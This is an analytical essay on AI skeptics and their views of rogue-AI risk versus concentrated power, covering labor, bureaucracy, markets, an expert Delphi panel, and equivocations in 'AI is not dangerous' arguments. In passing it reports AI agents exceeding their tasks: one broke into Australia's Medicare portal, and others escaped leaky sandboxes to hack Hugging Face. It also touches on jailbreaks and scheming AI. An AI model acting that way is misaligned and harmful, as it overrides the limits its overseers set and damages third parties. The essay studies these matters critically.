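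The essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. It is therefore not evidence against the risk of a general staging a coup with an army of loyal machines, or against the danger from tracking missile submarines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the social dangers are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities. But existential risks mostly lie outside the median outcome. Even if most people keep their influence in the median outcome, there could still be a one-in-ten chance that they permanently lose it, which would be alarming.

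### Whether people would still be needed

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to gradual disempowerment is that people will still have plenty to do. They expect a growing share of work to consist of telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

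In his July 2026 talk, where he denied that he and Kapoor are AI skeptics, Narayanan gave evidence from software engineering. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, and it is the only part that AI is speeding up. If AI made that third ten times faster, a 30-day job would still take 21 days, with 20 for the other two parts and one for the code. The engineer would be about 1.4 times as productive, and nobody would lose a job if customers then wanted 1.4 times as much software.

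Demand has often grown much more than that. Narayanan estimates that software employment has risen about 10,000-fold since programmers wrote machine code by hand, even though each new generation of tools made them nearly ten times more productive. There are more radiologists now than about a decade ago, when Hinton predicted that they would be almost extinct within five years. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

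Narayanan also thinks unreliability is holding back automation. His team tested models three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability, which includes whether a model gets the same task right every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He says that, for now, no agent can be general-purpose, fully automated and safe to use where mistakes have serious consequences, all at once.

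This is good evidence that AI has not yet made people unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they have kept their influence, because a profession can lose bargaining power without shrinking. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. That comparison may not be reassuring, since cranes and shipping containers let ports move far more cargo with far fewer workers.

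In the talk, Narayanan also allows that AI might come to improve itself, which could break the framework, but he says he isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". A company that claimed to have self-improving AI might mean only that its software tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work. At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Even then, he argues, the results would meet obstacles outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment would still have to go through trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

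Narayanan argues that most of AI's economic value comes from decades of work by the people who deploy it, so he rejects the idea that the first country to reach some milestone in AI will reap the economic rewards. If he is right, a company with a big lead in developing AI could not quickly take over the economy. But his argument is about economic power, and slow adoption would do little to stop people inside an AI company from plotting to seize power.

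### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe a danger that would remain even if everyone who used AI meant well. They consider it a mistake to think of language models as self-motivated agents in the making. In an earlier article in Science, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they and two colleagues, Alison Gopnik and James Evans, argued that such models let people use information that others have accumulated, much as writing and internet search do.

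Farrell and Shalizi use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganizing relationships among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples, and both can be monstrous for the people they disadvantage.

All these systems work by simplifying. An official can't know the circumstances of a million taxpayers, so she sorts them into categories. A buyer can see the price of copper without learning anything about the mine. Farrell and Shalizi call such a simplified picture a coarse-graining, and they consider a language model a coarse-graining of an enormous amount of text. They ask what information each coarse-graining discards and who gains or loses as a result.

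They take an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers and sold to the market, found that they could mix grain of different quality until the blend just qualified for a better grade.

For example, suppose grain that scores at least 80 out of 100 for quality sells for $1.00 a bushel, and grain that scores from 60 to 79 sells for $0.80. One farmer delivers 100 bushels that score 90 and receives $100. Another delivers 100 bushels that score 70 and receives $80. The elevator owner mixes them into 200 bushels that score 80 and sells the lot for $200. She makes $20 from the grading scheme before charging anything for storage. The first farmer gets nothing extra for grain well above the standard, and the second gets $0.80 a bushel for grain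 that the owner sells at $1.00.

The blend meets the standard, so the owner hasn't lied to the buyer. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them, but they had trouble organizing against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. Replacing one owner with a kinder one would have achieved little, because an owner who refused to mix grades would have earned less than her competitors.

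Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to create winners and losers in a similar way. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations. A human official who meets a strange case may come to understand the rule better, but an automated system applies the pattern it has learned, possibly with great confidence. A person with unusual circumstances may then lose a benefit and, like the farmers, be unable to explain what went wrong. No one has to intend this, and it would happen even if many companies competed to supply the software.

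These skeptics are more doubtful that AI will give rulers total control. Enthusiasts see a bureaucracy as a machine that distorts its leader's orders, and think obedient software would carry them out exactly if it replaced officials. In March 2025 Dean Ball, who soon afterwards went to work in the White House, wrote that managers could say "jump" to millions of AI agents, which would all ask "how high?" He noted that some Republicans wanted the president to have this sort of authority over the government.

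Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials spend much of their time reconciling goals that can't be measured on a common scale. A relief agency in the 1930s had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. More computing power would not have helped it find the best balance, because people disagreed about what "best" meant.

A dictator also needs to know what is going on. Chinese leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to also manipulate the documents that an AI system reads. Repression makes the problem worse, because people too frightened to protest leave no data that a model could use to predict a revolt. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took the grain, and more than 30 million people starved. An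 AI system trained to avoid inconvenient subjects could leave a government with similar blind spots.

Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than critics fear or enthusiasts hope. If so, a dictatorship run by AI might be less stable than it first appears. But a regime's ignorance can kill its subjects without bringing down its rulers, as when Mao's government survived the famine.

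Farrell and Shalizi also acknowledge that language models could help a state combine records now scattered across many offices. Some freedoms may depend on the state's inability to put together everything it knows.

The skeptics' most troubling evidence is about what people believe AI can do. Shortly after the 2024 election, one skeptic asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person said it didn't matter, because AI would match human abilities in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. A government that acts on such a forecast loses its experts even if the forecast is wrong, so even well-founded doubts about AI's abilities offer little protection if the people in charge don't share them.

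Farrell returned to these beliefs in a November 2026 interview, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026), where he named three forces behind the AI boom: the huge cost of training the leading models, visions of the future taken from science fiction, and physical infrastructure such as chips and data centers. He does not think Silicon Valley is carrying out a single plan, since venture capitalists and the major AI companies are fighting one another. The industry might come to resemble a utility under a few companies' control, or become a chaotic mixture of open-weight models that governments find hard to regulate.

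Farrell and Shalizi write that small, cheap models would favor a less centralized economy if they could do much of the work of large ones, so Farrell does not claim that power must concentrate. The two do not call any of this an existential risk, and they want people to spend less time arguing about whether AI will transform the human condition.

### Weak AI in powerful hands

Other critics think AI is dangerous because it works badly. In a 2023 essay, Gary Marcus distinguished the risk from superhuman AI from the risk from mediocre AI, which companies deploy widely even though it is unreliable. In his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he blames technology companies for rushing out such systems and for shaping the policies that should restrain them. He worries most about harms far less severe than extinction, including political disinformation and cybercrime.

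In a 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, Marcus said that investors who had put so much money into AI would want returns, and that this was pushing companies towards surveillance because they hold so much private data. A company whose chatbot disappoints its customers still has a record of what they told it, and may be more tempted to exploit that record than a company with a product people will pay for. If he is right, disappointing AI raises the risk of mass surveillance even though it lowers the risk of mass unemployment.

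The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* that the industry's use of AI devalues people's skills and makes systems harder to understand for those they affect, "whether or not the technology even works well". In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna consider much of what companies sell as AI to be hype, but they expect employers to use it to make jobs and public services worse.

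In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow describes one way this could happen. He calls a person helped by a machine a centaur, and a person who has to serve the machine a reverse centaur. In his radiology example, a hospital could use AI as a second opinion, so that radiologists read scans more slowly and catch more tumors. Or it could fire most of them and keep a few to approve the AI's findings at high speed and take the blame when the AI misses something.

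Narayanan reports that the number of radiologists has grown, which suggests that hospitals as a whole have not chosen the second option. Managers could still choose it, so this doesn't refute Doctorow, but something seems to have held them back so far, perhaps the need for somebody competent to check the scans. Doctorow's warning is more convincing where mistakes harm the public more than the employer, as in a benefits office.

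Several critics also argue that frightening stories about AI help the companies that tell them. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. His guest, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, says that AI data centers do great environmental damage and aren't really necessary. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that fear of extinction is positioning Anthropic and OpenAI to maximize their profits.

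A story can be both profitable and true, so this argument is weak evidence about whether dangerous agents are possible. It is more useful for understanding how a company could gain power. If investors and governments believe that one company will soon build a superintelligence, they may give it money and influence that its present products would not have earned. The company could keep much of that even if the superintelligence never arrived.

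### Better owners or different rules

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, applied here by asking whether the danger would remain under better owners, helps to separate these critics.

| Skeptic | Main doubt | Cause of the danger | Would better owners remove it? | Existential? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bender and Hanna; Doctorow | Ability | Employers and AI companies that put profit first | Largely | No |
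| Marcus | Ability | Careless companies, and investors who demand returns | Partly | Not his main concern |
| LeCun | Ability of language models | A few companies' control of information | No, there would have to be more owners | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Speed, and whether organizations will give AI unchecked power | People and organizations pursuing their own interests under capitalism | Partly | Unlikely |
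| Farrell and Shalizi | Agency | Simplifications that favor some people over others | No | They make no such claim |

Bender, Hanna and Doctorow come closest to accepting only the risk of misuse, if misuse includes lawful decisions that hurt other people. A hospital that overworks its radiologists, for example, could choose not to. But even these three would probably say that competition and the pursuit of profit make the bad choice more likely, so the difference is one of emphasis.

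The danger LeCun describes is structural in a limited way, because it comes from the small number of suppliers, which he thinks open models can increase. Marcus's point about investors is structural too, because any company that had borrowed or raised so much money would face the same pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor see structural pressures throughout the economy and believe regulation has often managed them. Farrell and Shalizi concede the most, since the farmers would have had the same problem even if the owners had been honest and more numerous.

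None of these critics endorses the full argument for gradual disempowerment. That argument doesn't depend on bad users, so anyone who blames only bad users has little reason to endorse it. It also requires AI to replace most people's work. Farrell and Shalizi don't believe that AI can replace a bureaucracy, so their view doesn't lead to the argument, though it might seem to.

Skeptics can call concentrated power the greater danger without thinking the danger is large. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from rogue AI at one in a million could call concentrated power a thousand times more dangerous and still think it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in catastrophe. LeCun ranks the capture of information first among AI's risks, but that ranking doesn't show how large he thinks the risk is.

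## Skeptics who doubt the social dangers too, and how common each view is

LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about rogue AI than about the people who control AI. The investor Marc Andreessen doesn't expect rogue AI either, but he also dismisses most of their other worries. He made his case in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture-capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published in June 2023.

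Andreessen considers five fears about AI and accepts only one, that it will help bad people do bad things. He rejects the fears that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality.

### Andreessen's case

He calls the fear of killer AI a category error. Like Zador and LeCun, he argues that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals ("AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals"), and he adds that people build, own and control it.

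On jobs, he says people wrongly assume a fixed amount of work, an error economists call the lump of labor fallacy. He expects the savings from automation to create demand for workers elsewhere, which Acemoglu and Restrepo treat as only one of automation's effects. Workers who use the technology also produce more, so employers compete for them by raising wages. In late 2019, after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

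He applies the same reasoning to AI that could do every existing job. Prices would fall almost to zero, people could buy far more, and entrepreneurs would create new industries employing both people and AI. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat.

This is the weakest part of Andreessen's argument, because people need an income to benefit from low prices. Suppose AI takes over a translator's work and her income falls from $1,000 a week to $10. If prices fall by 95%, her $10 buys what $200 used to, and she is much poorer. If they fall by 99.5%, it buys what $2,000 used to, and she is richer, though she has still lost her bargaining power. His argument requires prices to fall faster than wages, but he doesn't explain why that would happen if employers can also use AI for the new jobs.

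On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone. Tesla first built an expensive sports car, then used the proceeds to develop cheaper cars, and Elon Musk became the richest man in the world. Andreessen expects AI companies to compete hard for customers, and he expects those customers to end up with most of the value.

He could be right about the customers and still be wrong to dismiss concentrated power. Suppose a billion people each get $100 of benefit a year from a chatbot and pay $20 for it. Together they gain $80 billion, four times the company's revenue. But each person gains only $80, while the company has $20 billion a year to spend on running the service, lobbying governments or buying its rivals.

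Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks existing laws already forbid every misuse anyone has raised, and he wants to use AI to defend against attacks. But laws offer little protection when the government that enforces them is the one misusing AI.

Andreessen says the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI, because he believes its Communist Party sees AI as a way to control people and intends to spread it abroad. He also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and warns against letting a small group of Americans decide what it may say. He fears, too, that established companies will use safety regulation to form a cartel. So he fears concentrated power from governments, censors and companies that governments protect, but denies that it will come from companies competing in a free market.

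### Restatements since 2023

Andreessen has mostly repeated these views. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay. In the conversation, he argues that open markets should shape AI's future. Early in 2026 he called the panic about jobs "totally off base" in Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen*. That spring, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he said that stories of AI job losses were "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom.

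Common Dreams contrasts that prediction with layoffs that companies attributed at least partly to AI. Meta had just cut 8,000 jobs, and Intuit about 17% of its workforce. Both companies were also moving resources into AI, so the cuts don't prove that AI had taken over the laid-off workers' jobs. Layoffs at a few technology companies also can't refute a forecast about the whole economy.

In June 2026 Andreessen told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, such as regulation and policy choices. The conversation was titled *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), after the term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. CSIS says it also covered who bears the cost of AI and how to make the losses "survivable". Andreessen's influence has changed more than his opinions, since he now advises the US president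 on science and technology.

Others still deny that AI will end humanity. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) says that everyone who predicts this is selling something. He expects "the most magical age in human history" instead. But someone could agree with all of this and still ask who will own the AI.

Some investors are enthusiastic about AI but don't share Andreessen's conclusions. Musk has predicted a future without money, and the investor Vinod Khosla replied that money will stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla warns that the result could otherwise be a dystopia (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) expects AI to transform the economy but says that there is "genuine existential risk" and that the change must not serve only people who are already rich and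 powerful.

### Beliefs about markets

Andreessen's arguments about jobs and inequality depend on three beliefs about markets: that demand for human work will recover however capable AI becomes, that owners profit most by selling to everyone, and that competition will keep prices low. Neither argument uses the claim that AI has no goals, so accepting that claim alone gives a person no reason to accept any of the three.

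Someone who thinks AI is mediocre can't easily borrow Andreessen's arguments either. He expects AI to make production vastly cheaper and the savings to create new jobs. But the "so-so" technologies that worry Acemoglu and Restrepo save very little. Such a skeptic could still argue that most jobs are safe, but would need other reasons.

The belief about competition matters most for concentrated power. Andreessen predicts that customers will benefit if AI companies "have to function in a free market". Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, discusses what would happen if a few leading labs dominated AI, and defends open-source models as critical for competition, in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Their firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial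 interest in these positions. More importantly, if a few companies came to dominate AI, Andreessen could no longer rely on competition to protect customers.

### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests argued about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with technologists, academics and other public figures. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two they couldn't obtain.

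Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects on society. A third, GPT-4.1, checked these summaries against the transcript and combined them. DeepSeek and Claude then listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, sorting the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. GPT-4.1 again compared the results and produced the final version. For 76% of the conclusions, the models also supplied premises that guests had left unspoken. The process produced 1,943 relevant conclusions from 364 guest appearances.

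Andreessen concludes that fears of an uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded speculation. He argues that nobody can test these fears, and that they are contradictory because they require an AI system clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a bug to derail it. Neither argument is about jobs, prices or competition.

The study also compares OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect automation to eliminate jobs, and neither man's argument depends on whether AI has goals. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, whether the labor market will recover without government help, and how to weigh the benefits against the harm to those who lose out.

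Beliefs about competition can also support doubts about rogue AI. LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are manageable partly because breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Someone who came to doubt that breakthroughs will spread that quickly would have reason to worry more about both dangers.

To check the method, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 randomly chosen summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. When they reviewed an improved version in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. The students worked from summaries that models had written, so they could not catch mistakes in the summaries themselves.

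One student also noticed that the models had listed the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point about AI concentrating power as a premise rather than a separate conclusion. They had it supporting his conclusion that debates about aligning superhuman AI are a distraction. That choice was reasonable, but it means that a count of conclusions can miss some worries about power.

The models labeled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on up to three topics. The results for the topics closest to the dangers discussed here are below.

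| Topic | Conclusions | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential and extinction risk | 209 | 87 | 106 | 16 |
| Corporate and state power concentration | 138 | 25 | 101 | 12 |
| Dependency, loss of autonomy and deskilling | 115 | 39 | 53 | 23 |
| Jobs and labor markets | 120 | 66 | 36 | 18 |
| Economic inequality | 66 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
| Market competition and monopoly | 37 | 20 | 14 | 3 |

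Many others share Andreessen's optimism about jobs, inequality and monopoly, where optimistic conclusions outnumber pessimistic ones. On concentrated power, pessimistic conclusions outnumber optimistic ones four to one. That ratio probably exaggerates how worried the guests were, because people who aren't worried about concentrated power have little reason to bring it up.

### Optimists who are worried about people

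Koçak and colleagues also grouped the conclusions about existential risk by the kind of argument behind them. Eight speakers made eight arguments that the risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency. On this view, AI is a tool without a will of its own, and people cause harm by using it for purposes such as manipulation, surveillance and war. Four speakers made four more arguments that the real risk is that AI will amplify social and economic harms such as fraud, unemployment and inequality. The appendix lists all twelve arguments as optimistic.

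It lists seven pessimistic arguments, from seven speakers, that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. The speakers feared that a few organizations or states would use AI to monitor and subjugate whole populations, possibly forever.

A guest who said that AI will never rebel but will help governments spy on everyone could therefore count as an optimist. This makes sense if the label describes only the guest's attitude to existential risk. Of the 1,047 conclusions with more than one topic, 174 had different labels on different topics. The appendix lists one argument as optimistic about jobs because the speaker thought society could deal with unemployment and concentrated power was a much greater threat. Anyone who took "optimistic" to mean "unworried" would wrongly count such people among those who deny both dangers.

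### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study run over three rounds in late 2025, experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm within five years. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or damaged democratic norms on the scale of a civilization.

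Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes was a separate risk among the 24 and was not in the top five.

When the experts assumed that people would take practical steps to reduce the risks, they still gave power centralization a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They also put inequality and unemployment, which Andreessen dismisses, above 10%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Misaligned AI was not among those five, so the panel put its chance between 5% and 10%, which is too high to count as dismissing it.

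The ranking may also understate how much the experts feared rogue AI. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, the highest figure for any risk whose definition explicitly includes mass harm by misaligned systems as well as by malicious people. An expert who feared a scheming AI system could have expressed that under either heading.

These figures are weak evidence about permanent loss of influence. The world could recover from a $100 billion loss, and five years is probably too short for gradual disempowerment to happen.

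### How many people doubt both dangers

In an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in 2024, people who were worried about AI and people who weren't spent months discussing their disagreement and hardly converged, as Koçak and colleagues note. The skeptics thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction this century. They gave a much higher chance to a broader set of bad outcomes, some short of extinction, over the next thousand years. The longer period could account for much of the difference, so their answers don't show that they were more worried about social dangers this century.

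None of the three studies reports how many people doubt both dangers, and the separate totals don't determine it. Suppose 60 of 100 experts doubt that AI will become a dangerous agent, and 60 doubt that it will concentrate power. The number who doubt both could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

The podcast study also counts conclusions rather than people, and Fridman chose the guests and many of the questions. A guest who never mentioned concentrated power may have been worried about it, unworried or not asked. Neither the experts in the Delphi study nor the participants in the collaboration were a random sample of AI researchers or the public. Koçak and colleagues and the Delphi team have published their data, so other researchers could look for people who addressed both dangers and compare their answers.

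## Telling when "not dangerous" has changed its meaning

Someone who says that AI is not dangerous may mean only that it will never rebel. A few sentences later she, or somebody listening to her, may take this to mean that AI will do no serious harm. The argument that results has four steps:

1. Current AI has no goals of its own.
2. Something with no goals of its own is not dangerous.
3. So AI is not dangerous.
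4. So people can deploy AI without limits.

Philosophers call this mistake equivocation, or using a word in two senses as if they were one. Step 2 is plausible if "dangerous" means "dangerous as an agent", because something without goals can't scheme to achieve them. But step 4 follows only if "dangerous" means "dangerous to society", because people limit technologies to prevent many kinds of harm, most of which involve no scheming.

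The argument fails with either meaning. With the first, a city council could accept that face-recognition software will never plot against anyone and still ban the police from using it at demonstrations. With the second, step 2 is false, since asbestos has no goals and has killed a great many people.

A skeptic can still argue more narrowly that AI has no goals of its own, so limits meant only to stop it from plotting are unnecessary. Even this argument is open to doubt after an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal while working on an assigned task.

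The word "current" also disappears between steps 1 and 3, which is a separate mistake.

### Four shifts and a question for each

An argument can shift from the safety of agents to the safety of society in two sentences, as in this invented example: "The software has no will of its own, so nobody needs to fear it. The benefits office can let it reject claims without an appeal." A reader can expose the shift by asking who might be hurt if the software did exactly what its owner wanted. LeCun, who has warned since 2023 about a few companies controlling AI, does not make this mistake.

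A claim about today's systems can also turn into a claim about all systems. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that an AI takeover is mere science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Only the second statement is limited to the present. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every field where people are intelligent, so the weakness of current AI can't be his whole case. He also argued in Seoul that AI will improve gradually across many fields and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. That claim can be debated on its merits, but the question here is which systems the reassurance covers, and for how long.

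Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, once made this mistake. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Carlini went to an OpenAI dinner as Google's representative to argue that this caution was unreasonable. He was right about GPT-2. In a Cornell test of how credible its text was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size scored 6.72, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). But as Carlini (2025) writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 did no harm because it was incompetent, which was no reason to dismiss people worried about later models.

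In the third shift, "not existential" becomes "not serious". LeCun told Fortune that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents going rogue, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article's headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), applies "zero concerns" to extinction instead. A reader could easily conclude that he had one opinion about one danger, but the risk of such incidents and the risk of extinction need to be judged separately.

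LeCun did give a separate reason for not worrying about the incidents, calling them "totally preventable". Most car crashes are preventable too, but they still kill people. To spot this shift in meaning, a reader can ask how bad the harm would be if people eventually recovered from it. Carlini thinks many reasonable researchers skip this question. In his view, stories of extinction sound like science fiction to them, so they also dismiss risks that don't, such as cheap mass surveillance.

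The fourth shift is from "people do it" to "it is not an AI risk". LeCun said of the same incidents, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed people who had built "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain an agent during a test. He may well be right about who is to blame. He did not conclude that this is a management problem with nothing to do with the risks of AI, and doing so would be a mistake, because a leaky sandbox does no damage unless the agent inside can get out and break into another company.

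The useful question is whether the same people could have done as much harm without the AI. Carlini's example is an email scam that requires hours of research on each target. To use invented figures, suppose this research costs a criminal $200 per target, and one target in 50 pays $5,000. The criminal would spend $10,000 to make $5,000, so he gives up. If a language model does the research for $2 per target, he spends $100 to make the same $5,000. AI can therefore raise the number of crimes even though a person commits every one.

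### LeCun at Brown and at VivaTech

Two of LeCun's remarks from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In April he said AI agents might be dangerous. In June he said people who would block AI because they consider it dangerous are medieval obscurantists.

He made the first remark in a lecture at Brown University. He said that everybody in AI was talking about agents, but that almost none of these systems could predict the outcome of their actions. He called this a very bad way to produce an action and added that "it might be dangerous" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). He also described current language models as "intrinsically unsafe" (*AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2026).

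His complaint was about design. According to his slides, *World Models* (2026), an agent based on a language model goes straight from a situation to an action, without imagining what the action will do. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is developing systems with a world model, a component that predicts the consequences of possible actions. Such a system compares many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

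total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost is zero if the predicted outcome completes the task, and higher if it doesn't. The guardrail cost is high if the predicted outcome hurts someone. Suppose a robot can carry a tray to the kitchen by a path that knocks over a toddler or by one that goes around her. Both paths complete the task, so both have a task cost of zero. But the first path has a guardrail cost of, say, 1,000, so the robot takes the second.

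In a talk at ETH Zurich in June, also called *World Models* (2026), LeCun said that nobody could jailbreak such a system (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). He said that developers can make a language model safe only by training it further, and that there is always a way to break that training. But the guardrail in his own design protects the toddler only if the world model detects her. At Brown he promised only that these systems would not "knowingly" produce dangerous results.

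He made the second remark at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Days earlier, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called this a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. He compared language models to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that to "block this because you think it's dangerous" is "being a medieval obscurantist".

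He still acknowledged at the same fair that AI "does involve risks, and those risks must be mitigated", according to Maddyness. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes a shorter statement of his position: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

In November he repeated the charge of obscurantism against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He was responding to a video of Amodei warning US senators that a developer who releases a model openly loses all control over it. 观察者网 points out that the testimony dated from July 2023. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

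On the most charitable reading, LeCun is consistent because his two objections concern different things. At Brown he criticized a way of building machines that act, and proposed building them differently. At VivaTech he objected to a few people deciding who may use machines that answer questions.

LeCun also distinguishes two dangers, so he does not make the four-step argument. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called it "very dangerous" for culture and democracy if a handful of companies' systems supply all our information. In the same speech, he said the danger of bad people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons was "very widely overstated".

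The charitable reading is incomplete because the same model can answer questions and run inside an agent, and anyone who downloads it can connect it to tools. LeCun's two remarks therefore apply to the same software more often than the comparison with cars suggests. An agent can spread instructions for picking a lock, as a printing press does, and can also try to follow them.

His statements about further training are also hard to reconcile. In Zurich he said that there is always a way to break it, but in Seoul he offered it as reassurance, saying that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. Both could be true if the training works for ordinary users and the few who break it gain little that is harmful. That depends on his estimate that misuse is overstated, for which he gave no figures in the UN speech. He also said in that speech that language models are smart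 in only two areas, coding and mathematics. Breaking into computers is largely a matter of code, so one of the dangers he was dismissing falls in an area where he says the models are smart.

He has also said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If they can't contain an agent, it is unclear why thousands of strangers with the same model would do better. He might answer that defenders will have the model too, or that most people who download it will never run it as an agent.

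LeCun wants many suppliers of AI, but he says in his Brown slides that his company, AMI Labs, aims in the long run to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". He joked that this was a very modest goal. TechCentral.ie reports that the company is open source, which would make its dominance easier to escape.

### Present harms as evidence for rogue AI

People who fear dangerous agents can make the opposite mistake. Someone might say, "Software already denies sick people their benefits, and nobody can stop it. AI is out of control, and soon it will turn on us." The first sentence may describe a real injustice. But the software rejects claims because an office installed it and configured it to, so the injustice is hardly evidence that AI will pursue goals against its makers' wishes.

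Probability makes the mistake easier to see. Let G again be the claim that dangerous agents will exist, and let E be the news that the software has treated claimants unfairly. The news changes the odds of G as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(E|G) / P(E|not G)

An office could buy bad software whether or not dangerous agents are on the way. If the probability of E is 0.9 either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The news would raise the odds a little if it showed that institutions are careless with AI in general, because such institutions would also be worse at containing a dangerous agent. An agent breaking into a computer nobody had asked it to enter would be better evidence.

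Carlini comes close to this mistake when he places present harms and extinction on one spectrum and writes that fear of doom mostly takes existing worries "one step further". The spectrum is reasonable as a ranking of how capable the AI must be, since scams need models about as good as today's, mass unemployment needs better ones, and extinction would need better ones still. But one of his extinction scenarios also depends on the AI realizing that eliminating people is the best way to achieve its objective. Someone who doubts that AI will ever form such plans can accept every earlier point on the spectrum and still reject this scenario.

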